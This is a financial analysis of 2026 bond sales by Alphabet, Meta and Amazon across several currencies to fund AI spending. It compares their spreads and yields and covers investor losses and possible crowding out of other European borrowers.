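Austria borrowed €3.5 billion for 100 years in 2017 at a yield of 2.112%. In February 2026, just after Alphabet's sale, investors were offering €58.60 per €100 of face value, GlobalCapital reported. An original buyer had received about €17 in interest by then, so they had still lost about a quarter of their investment, before inflation. Austria had never missed a payment, and the price fell because the bond's yield rose by less than 1.6 percentage points.

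Alphabet's bond would fall less than Austria's for the same rise in yields, because Austria's 2.1% coupon leaves much more of its bond's value in payments many decades away. A one-point rise just after Austria's sale would have cut the price of its bond by about 31%, more than twice the loss on a 6% bond.

Investors who bought companies' century bonds in the 1990s did better, because interest rates fell for decades afterward and they kept earning a rate that new bonds no longer offered. For most of these bonds, changes in interest rates affected investors' results more than how the borrowers fared. Argentina is an exception. It defaulted and restructured its century bond in 2020, three years after selling it.

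Ralph also told Bloomberg that century bonds often appear when a market is near its peak. GlobalCapital cites the Dutch bank Rabobank, which sold one in 2010 and lost its AAA rating from S&P the next year. Borrowers naturally sell very long bonds when investors are eager and terms are good. Such periods do end, but investors cannot predict when from a few famous cases.

### Ten per cent down by July

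Greg Venizelos, a strategist at the wealth manager St James's Place, noted soon after the sale that the 100-year bond was not trading at a notable premium. Many of the orders were evidently inflated, because if investors had wanted the full £9.5 billion they ordered, those who received less than they wanted would probably have bid the price up.

On 23 July the 100-year bond's price fell below 90p per £1 of face value for the first time, to 89.978p, according to TMTPost's *Alphabet百年债首次跌破面值九成，超大规模云服务商债券信用利差走阔* (2026). Alphabet had sold the bond slightly below face value, so the price had fallen by close to 10% since the sale. Lyon (2026), in *Milestone Alphabet century bond already under pressure*, puts the fall by the same date at just over 7%. Lyon may have counted the interest that had built up since February, about £2.70 per £100, which would explain the difference almost exactly.

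A price near 90p means the yield had risen by about two-thirds of a percentage point. Most of that rise was due to higher gilt yields. The United States had attacked Iran in late February, and the war hurt long British bonds more than most because Britain imports much of its energy.

Investors had also become warier of hyperscalers. TMTPost reports that the bond's spread had reached as much as 139.8 basis points. If that spread is measured against the same gilt as February's 120 points, its widening accounts for at most 20 of the roughly 67 points. Alphabet's $90 billion of share offerings in June did not prevent the fall, although new equity should make a company's bonds safer because shareholders bear losses first.

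Gilts weakened further after the summer. Based on the 30-year gilt's yield on 1 October, Alphabet's 100-year bond would have been worth about £89.50 per £100 if its spread over that gilt had returned to its February level, or about £87 if the spread had stayed 20 basis points wider.

### Alphabet's spreads beside Amazon's

Amazon paid 53 basis points over gilts in September for its three-year sterling bond, eight more than Alphabet had paid in February. On Amazon's £1.25 billion tranche, that is £1 million a year. The yields differ far more:

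| Maturity | Alphabet's coupon, February | Amazon's yield, September |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4.125% | about 5.2% |
| 6 years | 4.625% | about 5.6% (estimate) |
| 15 years | 5.5% | about 6.4% (estimate) |

Amazon sold no 15-year bond, so the last figure lies between the yields on its 12-year and 19-year bonds. Alphabet's yields were probably a little above its coupons, so the true gaps are slightly smaller than they look. The gap on the three-year bonds is about one percentage point, and nearly all of it comes from the rise in gilt yields.

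The eight-point difference in spreads may partly reflect greater trust in Alphabet, whose ratings are one grade higher at S&P and two at Moody's. But investors had also begun to demand wider spreads from all the hyperscalers between February and September. The two companies' dollar bonds show how much the date matters. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026) and *Alphabet in $25 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026) list Alphabet's coupons.

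| Repayment year | Alphabet, February | Amazon, March | Amazon, July | Alphabet, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 4.8% | 4.875% | 5.3% | 5.45% |
| 2046 | 5.5% | 5.65% | 6.0% | 6.25% |

Each sale cost the borrower more than the one before, whichever company was borrowing. By August, Alphabet was paying more than Amazon had paid a month earlier, despite Alphabet's better ratings. A gap of eight basis points between sales seven months apart is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the two companies. If Alphabet had sold a three-year sterling bond in September, it might well have paid as much as Amazon.

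### Seven yen bonds

In May 2026 Alphabet sold its first yen bonds, raising ¥576.5 billion ($3.6 billion). This was the most a foreign company had ever raised in Japan in one sale, beating the record of ¥430 billion set by Berkshire Hathaway in 2019, according to Profit's *Alphabet sells yen bonds worth $3.6 billion* (2026).

The bonds run for 3, 5, 7, 10, 15, 30 and 40 years, with coupons from 1.965% to 4.599%. The five-year tranche raised ¥200.5 billion, more than a third of the total. Fukase reports in *Alphabet sells biggest yen bond on record by foreign issuer* that this tranche's spread was 50 basis points over mid-swaps, the midpoint of the swap rates that banks quote.

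Mizuho Securities, which helped run the sale, said both Japanese and foreign investors bought heavily. The 10-year bonds pay 3.189%, compared with 2.67% on a Japanese government bond, so a buyer earns about ¥5.2 million more a year on ¥1 billion. Government bonds had also become less attractive because their prices had swung widely as the Bank of Japan moved away from decades of very low interest rates.

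Taketoshi Tsuchiya, president of Fujiwara Capital, said Japanese investors still wanted more yield, while American investors were "showing signs of fatigue". Foreign borrowers had noticed the demand in Japan, and their yen bond sales had risen by more than 280% to ¥1.6 trillion for the year. Alphabet's sale was over a third of that.

Yen rates look much lower than dollar rates. Alphabet's 10-year dollar coupon was 4.8% in February and 5.45% in August, so a 10-year dollar bond sold in mid-May would probably have cost it around 5.1%. On ¥160 billion, about $1 billion at the time, the yen bond saves Alphabet about $19 million a year as long as the exchange rate stays the same.

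But Alphabet has to repay yen. If the yen rose by a little under 2% a year, from 160 to the dollar in 2026 to about 133 in 2036, repaying the ¥160 billion would cost $1.2 billion. The extra $200 million would cancel out ten years of savings. A weaker yen would increase the savings.

Alphabet could remove this risk with a cross-currency swap, but the swap would also remove most of the difference in interest rates. The 50-basis-point spread would carry over into the dollar cost, along with the cross-currency basis. That spread seems good compared with the 75 basis points over swaps that Amazon paid in the same week to borrow Swiss francs for six years, though the companies differ and the maturities are not quite the same.

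Google also sells advertising in Japan, so Alphabet could instead keep the low coupon and treat the yen debt as a natural hedge.

The gap between yen and dollar rates is also narrower for long loans. Alphabet's three-year yen coupon is about 1.7 percentage points below its three-year dollar coupon of February, but its 40-year yen coupon is only 1.15 points below the 40-year dollar one. The 40-year yen bond fixes Alphabet's rate at almost 4.6% until 2066, far above the near-zero rates for which Japan used to be known.

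### Francs, Canadian dollars and Australian dollars

Alphabet's Swiss franc sale in February raised CHF 3.055 billion, just above the CHF 3 billion record held by the drug company Roche. The five tranches range from CHF 905 million for 3 years at 0.427% to CHF 420 million for 25 years at 1.8675%. Alphabet pays about CHF 32 million a year in interest on all five. When Amazon followed in May, it paid 0.835% for 3 years and 2.0825% for 25 years.

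In Canada, Alphabet sold C$8.5 billion of bonds in four parts in May, a record that Amazon broke a month later. Investors placed orders for more than C$20 billion, about 2.4 times the amount on offer, according to The Star's *Alphabet returns to euro debt market for AI deal* (2026). Karl Schamotta, chief market strategist at the payments company Corpay, said that a crowded dollar market gave companies a reason to borrow elsewhere.

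Alphabet's August sale in Australia is better evidence for that explanation, because Australian interest rates are not low. The company raised A$5.5 billion ($3.89 billion) from kangaroo bonds, which are bonds that foreigners sell in Australia in the local currency. It was the largest company bond sale the country had seen. Orders reached about A$18 billion, more than three times the amount sold, according to Allens (2026), the law firm that advised the banks.

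Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Inaugural A$5.5 Billion AUD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026) lists four fixed-rate tranches and two floating-rate ones, which together account for A$2.25 billion. Alphabet had sold dollar bonds with the same four maturities earlier that month:

| Repayment year | Coupon in Australian dollars | Coupon in US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 5.2% | 4.625% |
| 2031 | 5.5% | 4.875% |
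| 2036 | 6.25% | 5.45% |
| 2046 | 6.9% | 6.25% |

Every Australian coupon is higher than its US dollar counterpart, by between 0.575 and 0.8 percentage points. A swap into US dollars would remove most of that difference, as it does with the apparent saving in yen. Alphabet still paid a "modest" amount more than its dollar bonds implied, according to GlobalCapital's *Alphabet floods Kangaroo market with record A$5.5bn debut*. It was evidently willing to pay a little more to reach new lenders.

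Alphabet added two more currencies in November, when it priced its first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars, with yields from 2.5% to 5.2%, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (2026). The 10-year Hong Kong dollar bond yielded 5.2%, close to what Alphabet pays in US dollars. Hong Kong ties its currency to the US dollar, so interest rates there tend to follow American ones, and Alphabet runs little exchange-rate risk on that bond unless the link breaks.

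Before the November sales, Alphabet had already issued $45 billion of US dollar bonds and $35.8 billion in foreign currencies, according to figures from its quarterly accounts cited in EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026). Foreign currencies made up 44% of that total, compared with a little over a third of Amazon's 2026 borrowing after its sterling sale.

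## Alphabet's and Meta's euro bonds of November 2026

Alphabet and Meta together borrowed €15 billion in the first week of November 2026, at clearly higher yields than a hyperscaler had needed to offer in the spring. Alphabet sold €6 billion of euro bonds on Monday 2 November. Meta sold $15 billion of dollar bonds on Tuesday and €9 billion of euro bonds, its first in any foreign currency, on Wednesday. Investors placed record orders for Meta's euro bonds, but only after Meta had offered them much more than Alphabet paid.

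### Alphabet's second euro sale of the year

Alphabet raised €9 billion in six tranches in May, EconoTimes reported. In November it raised €6 billion ($6.7 billion) in seven tranches, with maturities from 2 to 19 years. Orders passed €17 billion, or about 2.8 times the bonds on offer, according to a memo from the lead banks described in *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow* (Kitson, 2026).

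Alphabet's 19-year bonds yielded 5.29%, about 1.7 percentage points more than Bunds, according to 昭, 李 and 陈 (2026), in *美元市场融资成本上升，金融风险成为关注焦点，美科技巨头密集涌向欧洲发债*. Bunds therefore yielded about 3.6%, and the spread made up almost a third of Alphabet's yield. On Amazon's 19-year sterling bonds in September, the spread was 93 basis points, about a seventh of the yield.

That comparison exaggerates how much more expensive credit had become in two months, because long gilts yield much more than swaps, while Bunds yield only slightly more. Alphabet's 19-year bonds paid 185 basis points over mid-swaps, so Bunds of that maturity yielded about 15 basis points more than swaps.

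Alphabet also paid clearly more than it had in May, and 东方财富网's *Alphabet势将通过欧元债券发行筹集60亿欧元 付出更高溢价吸引买家* (2026) links the increase to a sell-off in corporate bonds over the pace of AI spending. Amazon's March euro bonds give an idea of how far rates had moved, because some mature in the same years as Alphabet's and Meta's. Amazon's figures are coupons, while the others are yields.

| Repayment year | Amazon, March | Alphabet, November | Meta, November |
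|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 3.7% | – | about 4.9% |
| 2038 or 2039 | 4.05% | 4.894% | 5.426% |
| 2044 or 2045 | 4.45% | 5.29% | about 6.05% |
| 2064 or 2065 | 4.85% | – | about 6.4% |

Alphabet paid about 84 basis points more than Amazon at both maturities, or €8.4 million a year on every €1 billion, even though it has better credit ratings. Yields had risen by November because investors wanted wider spreads from technology companies and because German, French and Italian government bond yields had climbed sharply in the preceding months, as 昭 and colleagues note, citing Deutsche Welle.

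### Meta's first bonds outside the dollar

Early reports put Meta's euro sale at €8.25 billion. The final amount was €9 billion, according to the filings that Rijo (2026), in *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065*, goes through tranche by tranche:

| Repayment year | Size | Coupon | Yearly interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | €1.75bn | 4.3% | €75m |
| 2033 | €1.25bn | 4.65% | €58m |
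| 2035 | €1bn | 4.9% | €49m |
| 2038 | €1.75bn | 5.4% | €95m |
| 2044 | €1.75bn | 6.05% | €106m |
| 2065 | €1.5bn | 6.4% | €96m |

Meta appears to have borrowed about twice as much in euros as it first intended. It planned to raise $20 billion in dollars and euros combined, according to 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026). The dollar sale raised $15 billion, which left about $5 billion to raise in euros, but the euro sale raised $10.1 billion.

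Meta also borrowed for longer than Amazon had. Its euro bonds have an average maturity of almost 15 years, compared with 10.4 for Amazon's, and €5 billion of the €9 billion is due in 2038 or later. By 2065, Meta will have paid about €3.7 billion in interest on the longest tranche, roughly 2.4 times the amount it borrowed on that tranche.

Citigroup and Morgan Stanley managed the sale, according to 每经网's *Meta启动首次欧元债券发行* (2026). They first offered spreads of about 140 basis points over mid-swaps on the shortest tranche and 370 on the longest, then cut them to 103 and 333. The cut of 37 basis points was more than twice what Amazon's banks achieved in sterling, but Meta's banks had also started from very generous spreads. If they cut the other four tranches by as much, Meta saves about €33 million a year.

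### What investors charged Meta and not Alphabet

Alphabet sold euro bonds two days before Meta, so investors had a recent price to compare with Meta's. Ehsan (2026), in *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*, compares the bonds closest in maturity and finds that Meta's spreads were 1.39 to 1.50 times Alphabet's. The spread was 263 basis points on Meta's 2044 bonds and 185 on Alphabet's 2045 bonds.

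Both companies pay their spread on top of almost the same swap rate, so the yields differ by much less in proportion. Meta's were 1.07 to 1.14 times Alphabet's. In percentage points, the gap grows with maturity:

- about 0.27 points on the bonds due around 2031
- 0.53 points on those due in 2038 and 2039
- about 0.77 points on those due in 2044 and 2045

The last gap costs Meta about €13 million a year on its €1.75 billion tranche.

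Investors appear to regard Meta as a riskier borrower than Alphabet at every maturity. Meta's spread is about 1.4 times Alphabet's at 18 years and at least 1.39 times at every other matched maturity. If investors were especially worried about Meta's distant future, the ratio should rise for longer bonds, and it doesn't seem to. Ehsan takes the wide gap on the 2044 bonds as a sign that lenders charge most for the years in which AI returns are hardest to forecast. Lenders do charge more for those years, but they charge both companies more.

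### Separating the spread from the government's rate

Meta's dollar bonds show most clearly how much of the increase came from the spread. Meta sold 30-year dollar bonds in October 2025, April 2026 and November 2026. For the first two sales, the coupons come from underwriting agreements listed by BamSEC, a database of company filings, and the order figures come from Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026).

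| Sale | Amount | Rate on the 30-year bond | Peak orders | Orders as a multiple of the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $30bn | 5.625% coupon | $125bn | 4.2 |
| April 2026 | $25bn | 6.3% coupon | $96bn | 3.8 |
| November 2026 | $15bn | 7.36% yield | $58bn | 3.9 |

The 30-year rate rose by about 106 basis points between April and November. 金融界 reported that the November bond paid about 220 basis points over Treasuries, nearly 90 more than the April one. The wider spread therefore accounts for around 85% of the increase, and higher Treasury yields account for the remaining 16 basis points or so. *Meta (NASDAQ: META) Joins Global Debt Hunt* (Prior, 2026) rounds the widening to a full percentage point, which would mean that almost none of the increase came from Treasury yields.

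These figures also imply a 30-year Treasury yield of about 5.16% on 3 November. Ten-year Treasuries had yielded more than 5.3% in early October, and longer bonds usually yield more than shorter ones, so government yields had probably fallen. Meta's borrowing costs stayed high because its spread had widened.

The split between spreads and Treasury yields is different for shorter bonds. The coupon on Meta's dollar notes due in 2031 rose from 4.55% in April to 5.85% in November. That increase of 130 basis points was larger than the one on the 30-year bond, yet spreads on five-year bonds rarely widen by more than those on 30-year bonds. If the five-year spread widened by no more than 90 basis points, higher Treasury yields account for at least 40 basis points of the increase, and probably more.

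Amazon's sterling sale in September was almost the reverse of Meta's 30-year dollar sale. High gilt yields made borrowing expensive for Amazon, but investors asked for a fairly modest spread. A company can wait for government yields to fall, which may happen for reasons unrelated to AI. A wider spread is more worrying for the borrower because it reflects what lenders think of the company, or at least how much more of its debt they are willing to own.

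Investors who had bought in April also lost money on paper. At a yield of 7.36%, a 30-year bond with a 6.3% coupon is worth about $87 per $100 of face value, so they had lost roughly an eighth of their investment in six months. They had received about $3 in interest per $100. These losses help to explain why buyers of the next bond wanted a larger margin.

### Dollars on Tuesday, euros on Wednesday

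Meta raised about $25.1 billion in two days, almost exactly what it had raised in dollars alone in April. Peak orders for the two sales totaled about $118 billion, compared with $96 billion in April. Some global funds must have ordered both kinds of bond, so the number of separate lenders grew by less than the increase in orders suggests.

The euro bonds have much lower coupons. Meta pays 5.85% on its dollar notes due in 2031 and 6.25% on those due in 2033, according to *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026), a Reuters report. The euro notes due in the same years pay 4.3% and 4.65%. With a coupon 1.55 percentage points lower on the €1.75 billion due in 2031, Meta would save about €27 million a year if the exchange rate never moved.

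As with Alphabet's yen bonds, a currency swap would remove most of that saving. For Meta to save money after hedging, investors would have to accept a lower spread in euros than in dollars. They don't appear to have done so at long maturities:

1. Meta's euro bonds pay 263 basis points over swaps for 18 years and 333 for 38 years, so a 30-year euro bond would have paid around 300.
2. Its 30-year dollar bond pays about 220 basis points over Treasuries, which themselves yield more than dollar swaps.
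3. If that difference was 70 basis points, as in the earlier example of a swapped sterling bond, the dollar bond pays about 290 over swaps.

The two spreads are close, but a swap into dollars would widen the euro one, as it would for Amazon's franc bonds. A hedged 30-year euro bond would therefore probably have cost Meta somewhat more than the dollar bond. There is no evidence in these figures that Meta borrowed more cheaply in Europe, although they assume a gap of 70 basis points between Treasuries and swaps, and a larger gap could reverse the result.

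Meta raised a lot of money without selling all of its bonds to the same group of investors. If it had tried to raise $25 billion in dollars, it might have had to offer a wider spread on the whole amount, as Amazon did in July, when investors were less nervous.

Sentiment in the dollar market still affected Meta's euro sale. European investors had seen the terms of Tuesday's dollar sale before they placed their orders on Wednesday, and many of them could buy the dollar bonds instead, so they had no reason to accept much less than American investors had just received. Borrowing in a second currency gives a company more buyers, but they look at the same accounts and worry about the same spending plans.

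### Why lenders wanted more

One reason was the pace of borrowing. Randy Vogel of Wilmington Trust told Marketplace that Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in the last week of October and Oracle sold another $10 billion at the start of November. Including Meta's dollar sale, the three companies raised $50 billion in less than two weeks.

Investors also expected the sales to continue. 昭 and colleagues report that Goldman Sachs forecasts hyperscalers will sell $420 billion of bonds in 2027. Bloomberg Intelligence expects a wider group, including "neoclouds" (smaller companies that rent out AI computing power), to invest nearly $4.5 trillion over three years.

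Doubts about the returns on this spending had also grown. Meta (2026) reported that its third-quarter revenue rose 26% from a year earlier to $64.6 billion, but its costs rose 68%. Operating income fell 37% to $13 billion, and the operating margin halved to 20%. AI spending was already reducing Meta's profits, whereas Amazon still had a record margin that quarter.

Both November borrowers were also spending more cash than they took in. Meta's free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion, down from minus $5.9 billion the quarter before, and its capital spending in the first nine months had more than doubled to $132 billion, according to EconoTimes. The Nasdaq share index, which includes many technology companies, fell 5% in October. 昭 and colleagues report that a portfolio manager at Bel Air Investment Advisors said bond investors were trying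 to discipline the companies by making them pay more.

S&P added a more formal warning on 30 October, four days before Meta's dollar sale. It kept Meta's rating at AA- but cut the outlook from stable to negative, meaning it may lower the rating over the next couple of years. In *메타, 미·유럽서 잇따라 회사채 발행⋯34조원 조달*, 정 (2026) attributes the change to the risk that AI investment would weaken Meta's cash flow. Moody's gave the new bonds its equivalent rating, Aa3, but with a stable outlook, and expected Meta to keep more cash than debt.

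S&P's decision probably raised Meta's borrowing costs somewhat, but it can't be the main reason they rose. Investors had already asked for wider spreads on nearly all of Meta's bonds in April, six months before S&P acted. Alphabet's yields rose too, although S&P and Moody's both give it a higher rating than Meta, with a stable outlook. Moody's also rates Meta one grade above Amazon, while S&P rates it one grade below, so the ratings alone give little reason to expect Meta to pay much more than Amazon.

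The pace of borrowing and the doubts about AI explain more, because they affect the whole group. Large technology companies were paying a bigger premium over other investment-grade borrowers than at any time since 2003, according to Bloomberg. General nervousness about lending to companies would not have pushed that premium so high. The cost of credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, was also close to a record for many of the companies.

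It is harder to say how much of the premium reflects fear of default rather than the supply of bonds. Assuming 40% recovery, as before, a spread of 263 basis points would cover a default chance of about 4.4% a year. For Meta's 2044 bonds, that implies a better-than-even chance of default before they mature. Few investors can believe default is that likely for a company with an AA- rating and $13 billion of operating income in a poor quarter. Annual interest on all the euro bonds is only about 1% of that income, annualized.

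Most of the spread must therefore compensate lenders for something else. They want compensation for the risk that Meta's bonds will fall in price when it or another hyperscaler sells more, as the April bonds did, and perhaps for holding more technology debt than they would like. Worries about AI returns add to both concerns, because a company whose investments pay off slowly has to borrow for longer.

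Winnie Cisar of CreditSights told Marketplace that higher rates can reinforce these worries. As a company's interest bill grows, investors become less sure that it can handle its debt and ask for still higher rates. Meta is far from that point. Its total debt was $83.7 billion at the end of September, and the two November sales added about 30%.

### Record orders at a higher price

Investors ordered €53 billion of Meta's euro bonds, nearly six times the amount on offer. The previous record for orders in a company bond sale in Europe was €31 billion, set by the brewer AB InBev in 2016. Orders for Amazon's euro bonds in March must therefore have been below €31 billion, which puts them in the lower part of the range that the reported dollar and combined totals allow.

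The higher spread seems to be the main reason Meta attracted three times as many orders as Alphabet. 정 cites Bloomberg's view that even investors who were cautious about AI found the yields hard to ignore. Novelty probably helped too. Meta had never sold a bond outside its home market, as 东方财富网's *Meta首次进军欧元债券市场 530亿欧元认购需求创历史纪录* (2026) points out, so European funds with a limit on each borrower had plenty of room to buy its bonds, while many of them already owned Alphabet's euro bonds from May.

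Some of the €53 billion in orders was surely inflated, so the cuts in the spread are firmer evidence of demand. Meta borrowed more than planned and still reduced the spread by 37 basis points on both its shortest and longest bonds, which banks can do only if enough buyers keep their orders. In the dollar sale, the banks cut the spread on the 30-year bond by 30 basis points.

The dollar orders peaked at 3.9 times the amount sold, about the average for large American technology companies in 2026, according to 金融界, and almost the same ratio as in April. Sylvia Jablonski, chief investment officer at Defiance ETFs, told Prior that the demand was real, partly because Meta still generates a lot of cash.

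But Meta kept that ratio by borrowing $10 billion less in dollars than in April and paying over a percentage point more to borrow for 30 years. At April's spread, it would probably have found far fewer buyers. An order book shows how much investors want at the price on offer, so a company can get record orders even when its borrowing is expensive.

Besides borrowing, Meta had expanded plans that could raise up to $97.5 billion from new shares, including as much as $60 billion sold gradually at market prices. New equity should make Meta's bonds safer, but investors still wanted a wide spread in November. Alphabet's share offerings in June had similarly not stopped the fall in its 100-year bond.

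### More currencies before December

After the euro sales, Alphabet issued its first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars in the second week of November, and demand was strong, according to *Anleger reißen sich um die ersten Asien-Anleihen von Alphabet* (2026), a German market report.

BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026) reports that a filing on 20 November showed Alphabet had raised another C$6 billion ($4.19 billion) in Canada, in four tranches. After its C$8.5 billion sale in May, this brought Alphabet's borrowing there in 2026 to C$14.5 billion, slightly more than Amazon raised in its record sale in June. The gap of about six months between the two sales gave Canadian funds time to collect interest and find room for more of Alphabet's debt.

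By then Alphabet had sold at least $46.7 billion of foreign-currency bonds in 2026, not counting those in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars. That was more than the $45 billion it had borrowed in US dollars in the first nine months of the year.

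## What the borrowing does to the markets that lend

Hyperscalers sell bonds abroad partly to avoid saturating the US market, as Bautzer and Chavez-Dreyfuss reported in *Banks get creative and look further afield as AI-fueled debt soars*. That moves some of the strain to smaller markets, where European utilities and carmakers borrow from the same funds. If those funds want a higher return after buying Meta's bonds, a utility may have to pay more to borrow too, an effect economists call crowding out.

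Staff at the European Central Bank (ECB) warned on 31 August 2026 that the hyperscalers' borrowing could raise costs for other borrowers, but they found little sign of this at the time. Evidence since then suggests that some other companies now pay slightly more to borrow as a result, probably less than a tenth of a percentage point. Government bond yields have risen far more, but mostly for other reasons.

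### The European Central Bank's warning

Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues (2026) warned in *Big tech, big debt* that the hyperscalers could make it harder for other companies to borrow and could eventually raise costs for governments. The hyperscalers' apparent size in the market depends on the measure. They had about €40 billion of euro bonds outstanding in August, a small part of the market, but had sold most of them recently and at long maturities. The last figure in the table comes from CEO Magazyn Polska's *EBC* (2026), which reported the ECB's update in November.

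| Part of the euro corporate bond market | Hyperscalers' share |
|---|---|
| All bonds in the main investment-grade indices | slightly over 1% |
| New bonds from non-financial companies | just under 10% |
| Growth in euro-area investors' holdings, year to March 2026 | 15% |
| Long-term bonds (November) | nearly 8% |

Duquerroy and colleagues looked for crowding out using records of bond sales, index data and what people in the market told them. They compared the average spread on euro bonds from Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft with the spreads of other companies rated from AA to BBB, all measured over swap rates. By 20 August the three companies' spreads had risen, while the others' had stayed roughly stable.

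Orders showed a similar difference. Hyperscalers' cover ratios (orders divided by bonds sold) began to fall mid-year, while those of euro-area companies stayed high. Some European companies reportedly avoided selling on the same day as a hyperscaler. This is a small inconvenience, but it could become a larger one if hyperscalers sell every few weeks.

The comparison cannot show what European companies would have paid if the hyperscalers had stayed away. The European companies' spreads might have fallen. Duquerroy and colleagues do not estimate the effect in basis points, and they present the analysis as their own views rather than the ECB's. They say future effects depend on whether the pool of investors grows along with the borrowing.

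### From a hyperscaler's bond to a utility's interest bill

In a hypothetical case, an electricity company's 15-year bonds pay 110 basis points over swap rates, and a hyperscaler with a better credit rating offers bonds of the same length at 160. An insurer with €200 million to invest from interest payments and maturing bonds had planned to put some of it into the electricity company's bonds, but buys the hyperscaler's instead.

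Other insurers sell electricity bonds to pay for the new ones. The price of the electricity bonds falls until their spread reaches 115 basis points. When the company next borrows, investors want at least that spread, because they can get it on its old bonds. The extra five basis points cost the company €250,000 a year on a €500 million bond.

The effect can start before the hyperscaler sells anything, if investors keep cash ready for the sale or already ask for a wider spread.

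Bond indices can add to the pressure because they typically weight each borrower by its share of the debt outstanding, so a company that borrows more gets a larger weight. If €40 billion was about 1.1% of the euro index, the whole index was worth around €3.6 trillion. The €15 billion that Alphabet and Meta borrowed in November would then add about 0.4 percentage points to the hyperscalers' weight.

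A €1 billion fund that tracks the index would have to hold about €4 million of the new bonds. It could buy them with new money from clients or by selling about 0.4% of each of its other holdings. One sale has a tiny effect on any other bond, but the effect builds up over many sales.

### How to tell crowding out from a general rise in rates

A company's borrowing costs can rise without any crowding out. The invented electricity company might face either of these changes:

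| | Government yield | Spread over it | Company's yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3.0% | 1.1 points | 4.1% |
| After a general rise in rates | 3.7% | 1.1 points | 4.8% |
| After crowding out by other companies | 3.0% | 1.3 points | 4.3% |

A general rise in interest rates makes borrowing more expensive for a company, but only a wider spread over government bonds would be evidence of competition from other corporate borrowers. It would not be proof, because spreads also widen when investors fear a recession.

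Comparing companies helps to separate the effect of recession fears from the effect of competition from hyperscalers. Recession fears usually hurt weak companies most. Competition should do most harm to strong companies with long bonds, because those bonds are the closest substitutes for the hyperscalers' own. That harm should also be greatest around the days when hyperscalers announce bond sales, and other companies should get fewer orders or postpone their own sales.

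Crowding out of governments is harder to detect because it raises the government yield itself, so it does not show up in a company's spread over that yield. Researchers would have to compare countries, or estimate what yields would have been without the companies' borrowing, given inflation, central-bank rates and deficits.

### Losses on the hyperscalers' own bonds

So far, the borrowing has most clearly hurt investors who already owned hyperscaler bonds. By July 2026 they had lost money on bonds in US dollars, Canadian dollars and pounds, and the losses grew in the autumn.

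| Bond | Period | Approximate change in price |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, US dollars, due 2046 | March to July | −4% |
| Alphabet, sterling, due 2126 | February to July | −10% |
| Alphabet, US dollars, due 2046 | February to August | −8% (estimate) |
| Amazon, euros, due 2045 | March to November | −10% (estimate) |
| Meta, US dollars, 30-year | April to November | −13% |

The estimate for Alphabet's dollar bond uses the coupon on the bond with the same repayment year that Alphabet sold in August. The estimate for Amazon's euro bond assumes that the bond yielded as much in November as Alphabet's new one. This may understate the loss, since Alphabet has a better credit rating than Amazon. The figures exclude the interest that holders received.

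Higher government yields caused much of these losses, especially on the sterling bond, but spreads had also widened. Around Amazon's July dollar sale, traders were selling older bonds from Amazon, Nvidia and Oracle, and Dina concluded that buyers were "running out of space, not confidence".

The hyperscalers were therefore crowding out one another. A fund that has reached its limit on technology debt has to sell one technology company's bonds to buy another's, but it can keep its utility bonds. The problem remained in October, when credit strategists complained that companies gave too little warning of their AI borrowing plans, according to *AI bond deluge tests credit market’s appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026). Without that warning, a fund manager cannot easily plan how much room to leave for new bonds.

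### What other borrowers paid

The European bond market coped easily with the hyperscalers' borrowing in the spring. On the day in May when Alphabet sold €9 billion of bonds, a bank sold bonds in three parts and ended with €8.7 billion of orders, according to GlobalCapital's *Fear not the hyperscalers*. Banks and other financial companies sold €21 billion of bonds that week. This is weak evidence, because bank bonds differ from the long-dated industrial bonds that compete most directly with Alphabet's.

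There is better evidence of crowding out in Canada. Spreads on company bonds widened by 2 or 3 basis points after Amazon's June sale, as fund managers sold long-dated utility bonds. The timing and the type of bonds sold are both consistent with Amazon's borrowing crowding out other companies. But the effect was small, adding at most C$150,000 a year to the interest on a new C$500 million bond.

In August, strategists at the French bank BNP Paribas found signs of pressure in the credit default swaps of companies that have nothing to do with AI. The cost of these swaps, which protect against default, had risen by more than 10% since the end of 2025 for the luxury group LVMH, the drug company Sanofi and the defence company BAE Systems, according to Bloomberg data cited in *AI巨头疯狂发债，全球最安全公司也被拖下水* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Josh Farber, who runs European credit strategy at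 the bank, said all high-quality credit was competing with the hyperscalers for capital.

A 10% rise is small in absolute terms; if protection on €10 million of debt had cost €35,000 a year, it would now cost €38,500. BNP Paribas did not name the companies in its own analysis, and the three in Bloomberg's data look riskier for other reasons too, such as weaker sales of luxury goods. The figures fit Farber's explanation but cannot confirm it.

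Some evidence from September points the other way. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reported that investors in highly rated debt were cautious about AI-related bonds but bid eagerly for those of banks and industrial companies. Investors who have enough technology debt may want other companies' bonds more, which would hold those companies' spreads down. Bonds that American companies sell in foreign currencies are called Reverse Yankees. GlobalCapital's *Don't fear the Reverse Yankees*, also from September, found little evidence that American companies were crowding out European ones.

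BNP Paribas was more worried. The Next Web's *BNP says AI borrowing will end the credit bull market* puts the cost to European borrowers at six basis points, or €300,000 a year on a €500 million bond. The bank's analysts noted that investors faced too many government bonds as well as company bonds. BNP Paribas has little reason to exaggerate the problem, since it lends to AI companies and was a lead bank on Amazon's Swiss franc bond sale.

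Spreads on European investment-grade bonds then widened by 11 basis points in October, Hedgeweek reported. The hyperscalers' own bonds cannot account for much of that, because they make up only slightly over 1% of the index. Even if their spreads had risen by a full percentage point, the average would have risen by only about one basis point, so other companies' spreads must have risen by around ten.

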